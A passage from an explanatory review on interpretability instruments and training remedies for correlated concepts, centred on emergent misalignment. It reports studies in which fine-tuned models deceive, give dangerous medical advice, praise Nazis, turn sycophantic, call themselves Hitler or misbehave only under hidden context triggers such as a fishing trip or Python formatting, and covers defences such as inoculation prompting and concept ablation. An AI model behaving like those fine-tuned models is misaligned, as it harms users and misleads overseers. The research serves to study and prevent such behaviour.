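An autoencoder with enough latents can still mix concepts if too few latents can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from 50 correlated concepts, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with an average of 11 active latents learned the concepts exactly. With only 5, every latent was a mixture of concepts. This autoencoder had a lower squared error (2.73) than one built by hand from the correct concepts and also limited to 5 active latents (4.88).

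Researchers often choose between autoencoders by comparing their errors at the same number of active latents. In this experiment, researchers using that comparison would reject the correct autoencoder in favour of one that merged the concepts. Raising the limit on active latents later in training didn't fully repair the damage. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that most autoencoders in common use have too few active latents.

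Mueller and colleagues compared probes and autoencoders on the same four concepts. They recommend probes when the researcher knows which concept to look for, because probes identified the concepts better at correlations of up to 0.9. Performance usually declined as the correlation rose, but one kind of autoencoder, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, did about equally well at every correlation.

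### What an instrument reads and what a model uses

An instrument that detects a concept well may still not show how the model uses it. Most of the latents that Mueller and colleagues examined responded to only one concept, but steering with the latent most closely tied to a concept changed other concepts too. The researchers divided the effect on the intended concept by the combined effect on all the others. The average ratio for each type of autoencoder was between 0.25 and 0.84, so on average the combined side effects were larger than the intended effect, though for some latents the intended effect was larger. Because the side effects were added together, each one could still be smaller than the intended effect. A side effect of steering is therefore not enough to show that an instrument, or the model, has merged two concepts.

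Tiwari and colleagues studied the same gap using Bürger and colleagues' truth probe. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 16,384 latents. They ranked the latents by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, then again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 22 latents were in the top 200 of both rankings.

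The researchers then removed latents and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing 16 latents that were high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing sets of the same size that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random sets changed 1%. The shared latents had more effect, as expected, since the researchers had chosen them partly for their influence on the answer. The more useful finding is that the model depended little on most of what the probe read. The contrast was weaker, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers chose the latents on one half of the data and tested them on the other.

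*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) similarly reports that in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the features that produce a probe's score are mostly not those that drive the model's text. These results count against using the angle between two probes to test whether a model uses a distinction, because both directions may consist largely of features that the model does not use.

### Simple concepts hide complex ones

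Some instruments detect whatever varies most in the activations. Lampinen and colleagues showed that this favours simple concepts even when a network uses a complex one just as much. They trained a small network on lists of 32 bits to report separately a simple feature, the value of one bit, and a complex one, whether four other bits contained an odd number of 1s. The network got both right on every new example.

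The easy property nevertheless dominated the activations just before the output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up written for neuroscientists, reports that the easy property accounted for more than 50% of their variance and the hard property for about 5%. A plot of the two largest principal components shows two clear clusters, which match the easy property, and no sign of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still gave the easy answer perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better.

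The network had kept the hard property, although someone relying on the plot would conclude that it was lost. The network's output layer, a linear classifier, recovers that property perfectly from the same activations, so a linear probe with the right labels could too. Steering confirmed that the network used both properties. Adding a vector for either one could reverse all the network's answers about it and leave the other answers unchanged, except when the vector for the hard property was extremely large.

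Networks learn easy properties first, which explains part of the imbalance. When the researchers taught the network the hard property first, the gap narrowed but did not close. A complex property can also be computed in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. Properties present in 10% of examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. The difference between honesty and obedience is likely to be both rare and complex, so a method that ranks concepts by variance could easily miss it.

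Researchers can't just correct for networks' bias towards simple properties, because the bias sometimes reverses. In one set of images, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

The follow-up shows that comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. By a standard similarity measure, a network that computes both properties looks almost the same as one that computes only the easy one. Networks trained only on the same hard task can even look less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks. Two models with similar activations may therefore differ in whether they represent a goal-relevant distinction.

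### From test results to the three states

The table shows how the four tests combine. Each result holds only for the layers, inputs and behaviours that the researcher tested. A verdict of "lost" is always provisional, because another instrument might still find the distinction. Many real results will fall between success and failure.

| Decoding on decorrelated data | Compared with an untrained network | Removing or swapping the concept | Another instrument | Most likely state |
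|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Any result | Behaviour changes selectively | Succeeds | Kept and used |
| Succeeds | Better | No effect at any layer | Succeeds | Unused, though training strengthened it |
| Succeeds | No better | No effect at any layer | Succeeds | Unused, and probably left over from the input |
| Fails | Any result | Changing only the concept in the input changes behaviour | Any result | Misread |
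| Fails | Any result | No effect | Succeeds | Misread by the first instrument, and probably unused |
| Fails | No better, or worse | No effect | Fails at every layer | Lost |
| Not tried, or the probe's training data were correlated | Any result | Not tried | Not tried | Unknown, because the probe may follow a confounder |

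## Which changes to training keep correlated concepts apart?

When tests suggest that a network has lost the distinction between two correlated concepts, or has learned to rely on the wrong one, developers have to change the training. The original data did too little to make the network separate the concepts, so every remedy has to add something that will. Developers can add tasks, labels or penalties, and with language models they can also describe the unwanted behaviour in words.

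### A second task

The self-driving network could merge red lights and pedestrians because the car had to stop for both. This left 27 ways to assign concepts that still fit the labels. If the developers add a second task whose answer depends only on pedestrians, such as whether to sound a warning, the network's concepts must give the right answer to both tasks.

| True state | Stop? | Sound a warning? | Outputs that fit the first task | Outputs that fit both tasks |
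|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | 1 | 1 |
| Red light only | Yes | No | 3 | 1 |
| Pedestrian only | Yes | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Number of maps | | | 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |

All four remaining maps report a pedestrian exactly when there is one, so the ambulance would always stop for people. The maps differ only in whether they report a red light when a pedestrian is present.

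Marconato and colleagues prove that a network trained on several tasks must satisfy all their rules at once. In their experiment, they gave networks only three pairs of handwritten digits. With each of the three neuro-symbolic methods they used, networks trained to add the digits scored 0.0 out of 100 at recognising them. Networks trained to multiply the digits scored between 37.6 and 78.1, and those trained on both tasks scored at least 98.3.

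A second task helps much less if the concepts never appear separately. When every training image shows either both a red light and a pedestrian or neither, 48 maps fit the first task and 32 of those also fit the second. The developers would also need images that show one without the other, much as CoinRun agents needed some levels with randomly placed coins.

### Concept labels and reconstruction

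Labelling the concepts directly is more effective, but it takes work. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, calculate how much each label helps. A labelled state has only one permitted output, so labelling the images of lone pedestrians cuts the 27 maps to 9, and labelling lone red lights as well cuts them to 3. To rule out every shortcut this way, the number of labelled states has to grow in proportion to the number of possible states. The real driving scenes have 21 yes-or-no concepts, which give about 2 million combinations, though many never occur on a road.

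In reconstruction, which needs no labels, developers train the network to rebuild each image from the concepts it outputs. This is possible only if different states have different outputs, so the three states that require stopping can swap outputs but can't share one. That leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible maps from these states to outputs.

The 6 remaining maps are not safer on average than the original 27. Only 2 of the 6 indicate a pedestrian in both of the states that contain one, compared with 12 of the 27. Reconstruction makes the network distinguish the states but doesn't make it label them correctly. A network could label every lone pedestrian a red light and every lone red light a pedestrian, and still rebuild the images perfectly. In a test with three bits, Marconato and colleagues found that a network learned the wrong concepts even after reconstruction had reduced the number of maps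 from 65,536 to 576.

Marconato and colleagues compared these remedies in their longer study, using the addition task in which no training pair mixed even and odd digits. They also tested an entropy penalty, which encourages a network to use all ten digits equally often. The table gives scores for recognising the digits.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
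|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single change to training worked reliably, and the best combination depended on the method. The researchers suspect that Semantic Loss did worse because it predicts the sum with a separate neural layer, which can more easily compensate for wrong concepts.

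On the real driving scenes, labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score, as described earlier, but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2. The network still merged the concepts involved in left turns, because many labels marked those concepts as absent when they were needed to explain the turn.

### Why independence is the wrong target

Another approach is to split a network's representation into parts, one for each concept, and penalise any statistical dependence between the parts. This fails when the concepts themselves are correlated. In the example of 1,000 answers, honesty and instruction-following agreed 980 times, so two parts that represented them perfectly would also agree 980 times and could not be independent.

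Suppose the honesty reading is perfect and the instruction reading has to be independent of it. The instruction reading must then give "follows instructions" equally often for honest and dishonest answers, although 98% of the honest answers and 2% of the dishonest ones follow instructions. The best instruction reading that does this is correct for only 520 of the 1,000 answers. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that if two attributes are dependent, independent parts of a representation can't each contain full information about their own attribute.

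They propose a weaker condition:

I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0

Here s₁ and s₂ are the attributes, and z₁ and z₂ are the parts of the representation that encode them. I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) measures how much information the two parts share once s₁ is known. Perfect readings meet the condition because a perfect honesty reading is the same for every honest answer, so it can't vary with the instruction reading among those answers. An honesty reading that tracks instructions instead fails the condition, because it still varies with the instruction reading among honest answers.

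The researchers first compared the conditions on a problem they could solve exactly, in which a linear model had to recover two attributes from noisy measurements. The two attributes had a correlation of 0.8 in training.

| Training objective | Variance explained at a correlation of 0.8 | Variance explained at a correlation of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| With independent parts | 69.8% | 65.0% |
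| With conditionally independent parts | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The ordinary model estimated each attribute as 0.81 times that attribute's measurement plus 0.14 times the other attribute's measurement. Using both measurements reduces the effect of noise while the attributes are correlated, but adds errors when the correlation ends. The model trained for conditional independence was one percentage point less accurate on the training distribution, but its accuracy did not fall when the correlation disappeared. A penalty on the angle between probes, like Singh's, could have the same flaw as full independence if it required the probes' readings to be uncorrelated on correlated data.

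Funke and colleagues took images with the same value of one attribute and shuffled the other parts of their representations between them. They trained the network until a second network could no longer distinguish the shuffled representations from real ones. They tested the method on celebrity photographs in which most of the men smiled and most of the women did not. An ordinary network failed to recognise 49% of the unsmiling men, while the network trained with conditional independence failed to recognise 25%.

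The method needs labels for both attributes, though it also helped when many were missing. It works only for attributes with separate categories, and it needs more computation as the number of attributes and categories grows.

### When fine-tuning on one bad behaviour brings others

Developers of language models usually start with a model that already represents many concepts and fine-tune it on a narrower set of examples, which creates a related problem. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

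Every training example is about code, so the data fit at least two rules: "write insecure code" and "behave badly in general." *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence from Soligo and colleagues that the general rule requires a smaller change to the model's weights and is more stable.

How often this happens depends on the model and the data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both training runs. Those two had more than 200 billion parameters, but other data can affect much smaller models. In the study by Kaczér and colleagues, a model with 7 billion parameters gave misaligned answers to general questions 4% of the time after training on insecure code, and 20–26% of the time after training on bad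 legal, medical or security advice.

A fine-tuned model may still represent distinctions it no longer acts on. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its honesty on the MASK benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty direction taken from the original model reduced misaligned answers to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method, and raised honesty to 79.4% or 74.6%. The direction still influenced the model's answers after fine-tuning. However, steering did more than reverse the fine-tuning, because honesty rose well above its original level, and more than half of the misaligned answers remained.

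Removing a safeguard on one topic can also weaken it on others. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained two models to stop refusing requests about one topic and measured their refusals on six others. When the topic was general safety, the models also refused fewer requests about cybersecurity and bias. When it was cybersecurity, the main side effect was on general safety.

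This pattern matched how the topics overlapped before the training. In the early layers of one model, the safety direction was similar to the activations for all the other topics, while the cybersecurity direction was most similar to the activations for safety. The match is only suggestive, because the researchers intervened on just two topics and overlap between the requests themselves could also explain it. Adding examples of refusals from the affected topics restored much, but not all, of the lost behaviour.

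### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Separating a narrow behaviour from a general one normally requires training examples that show one without the other. With inoculation prompting, developers instead add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when they use the model. Two teams developed the method at the same time and gave it the same name.

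Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The two traits were perfectly correlated, and a model trained in the usual way learned both. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the prompts included an instruction to use capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

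Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. If it raises the model's probability of answering in Spanish from 1% to 99%, little error remains in the choice of language, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish without the instruction. The capitals are still unexpected, so the model learns to use them. For the same reason, networks learn little about a core feature once a shortcut predicts most of the labels, but here the developer uses the effect to limit learning of an unwanted trait.

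An inoculation instruction works only if the model has already learned what it means. In one experiment, researchers first trained a smaller model on the fact that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar instruction about Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect. Inoculation can therefore keep a model from merging two traits in its behaviour, but only if earlier training has separated them in the model's representation.

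The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviours. For insecure code, an instruction that described the code's flaws also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention the flaws had no such effect.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a spurious correlation. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or below. Accuracy fell when they reversed this correlation in the test reviews. In the best case, giving the model an instruction during training that described the correlation recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions about food or shoe size did much worse.

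They also trained a small model on conversations in which the user proposed a solution to a maths problem and was always right. The agreement in these data was sincere, but there were no examples of disagreeing with a mistaken user, so the model became sycophantic. Instructing the model during training to treat the solution as correct reduced the sycophancy for most wordings, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the maths. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

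Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually worked better during training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. Developers can therefore compare instructions before training to choose one. This method failed in a fifth case, where no instruction brought out the behaviour, probably because the model had not learned to follow instructions. Training with these instructions, called inoculation, also made two of six models more likely to misbehave when a user asked them to.

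### How inoculation compares with other defences

Kaczér and colleagues compared inoculation with several other defences on Qwen2.5-7B. One penalised departures from the original model's predictions. Another added an "evil" direction to the activations during training, which works like an inoculation prompt without words. Others mixed in 5% ordinary examples, chosen at random or by a selection method. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions after training on bad examples from four fields.

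| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
| Inoculation prompt | 1.9 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 17.9 |
| Penalty for departing from the original model | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| "Evil" direction during training | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Random ordinary examples | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Selected ordinary examples | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Inoculation removed between a third and a half of the misalignment, much less than the other methods did, though it did better in a model with 32 billion parameters. Each figure comes from one training run.

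The selection method favours examples that an aligned model finds much more likely than deliberately misaligned models do. "Behave well" and "behave badly" lead to different predictions on these examples, so the examples serve the same purpose as the 20 mixed answers in the honesty data. The developer needs some misaligned models for comparison, but these can be trained on data from other fields. For the code result, for example, the misaligned models were trained on legal, medical and security advice.

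The more effective defences can prevent the model from learning other things. With the penalty, the model learned almost nothing about an algebra task that gave the usual operators new meanings, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38%. In a separate test, reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy on maths problems from 66% to 91%. Adding the "evil" direction kept accuracy at 66% or reduced it to 38%, depending on the strength, but an inoculation prompt did no harm.

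### The behaviour can return with its context

A low rate of misaligned answers doesn't show that the bad behaviour is gone. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The model had learned to behave badly in settings connected with the sea.

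The same happened when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When they asked it to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. Further training on 10,000 good conversations worked better, leaving a rate of 0.41% with the code format. The ordinary examples in the comparison by Kaczér and colleagues could have hidden some misalignment in a similar way.

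Inoculation has the same weakness. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to call itself Hitler in 31% of its answers about its name. Adding an inoculation prompt about playing unexpected characters during training nearly always prevented this. But when the same prompt was used after training, the rate rose to close to 100%. The rate was also substantial with some prompts that told the model never to adopt such characters.

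Training on the model's own responses made inoculation prompts less likely to bring back misaligned answers. In a test with false answers to trivia questions, the original inoculation prompt brought them back 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the training responses came from another model. Prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning no longer had any effect on GPT-4.1, but another model did not improve in this way. This matters because, as the paper reports, Anthropic has used inoculation in the reinforcement learning of its production models, which probably also learn from their own responses.

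Other studies help explain which prompts bring a behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings the behaviour back more strongly when it produces activations closer to those of the training context. Similarity between activations predicted this effect better than similarity between the texts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the inoculation. Prompts containing the word raised misalignment, often even when they negated the word.

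Some of inoculation's apparent success may come from the change of prompt alone. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with an arbitrary prompt unrelated to a trait can also keep the trait from appearing once the prompt is removed. For the same reason, a fixed prompt can suppress the wanted trait too. Rephrasing the inoculation prompt in many ways restored the wanted trait, but often brought back some of the unwanted one as well.

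### Deleting a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, acts on activations instead of prompts. Researchers look for directions that represent an unwanted concept and delete them from the activations while they fine-tune the model. For a direction v of length 1, each list of activations h becomes

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Training can't reduce its errors by using a direction that is always zero, so it has to fit the examples in some other way.

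Schreiber and Goldstein report that this method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, and balanced safety and task performance better than their own method did. But it required a sparse autoencoder for each model and people to interpret what the autoencoder found. They add that the method has not been tested across a wider range of models.

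Another difficulty is that deleting one concept's direction weakens concepts entangled with it. In the earlier illustration, honesty lay along (1, 0) and instruction-following along (0.8, 0.6). Deleting the instruction-following direction turns (1, 0) into (0.36, −0.48), which has length 0.6. The model could still use what remains, but the honesty signal would be 40% weaker during training.

Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping training early. Models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of seven cases, training could be stopped when the model had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. Early stopping requires no change to the data or the activations. However, one of these early-stopped models, Qwen3-235B, behaved much like the fully trained version when given adversarial prompts.

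### Someone has to know which distinction matters

Early stopping depends on knowing what the model should not learn, because the researchers could choose a stopping point only by using a test for misalignment. Reconstruction needs no such knowledge, so it can't ensure that a network classifies a pedestrian as a pedestrian. The other remedies need a person to name the distinction or supply examples that break the correlation. Wichers and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of inoculation, and Funke and colleagues say that their method depends on knowing in advance which correlations to ignore.

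The description doesn't always have to be precise. The instruction about a malicious assistant reduced misalignment even when Tan and colleagues trained a model on unpopular tastes in art and music, which are not malicious. They could also block a hidden trigger by mentioning "an unusual token", without knowing which token it was. In the restaurant reviews, though, specific instructions worked better than vague ones.

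Funke and colleagues suggest that future methods could find unreliable correlations by comparing data from several environments. For the pneumonia classifier, scans from more hospitals might show that the metal token predicts the disease in some places but not in others. The developer would then not need to suspect the token in advance, but someone would need to have collected scans from hospitals where the correlation fails.
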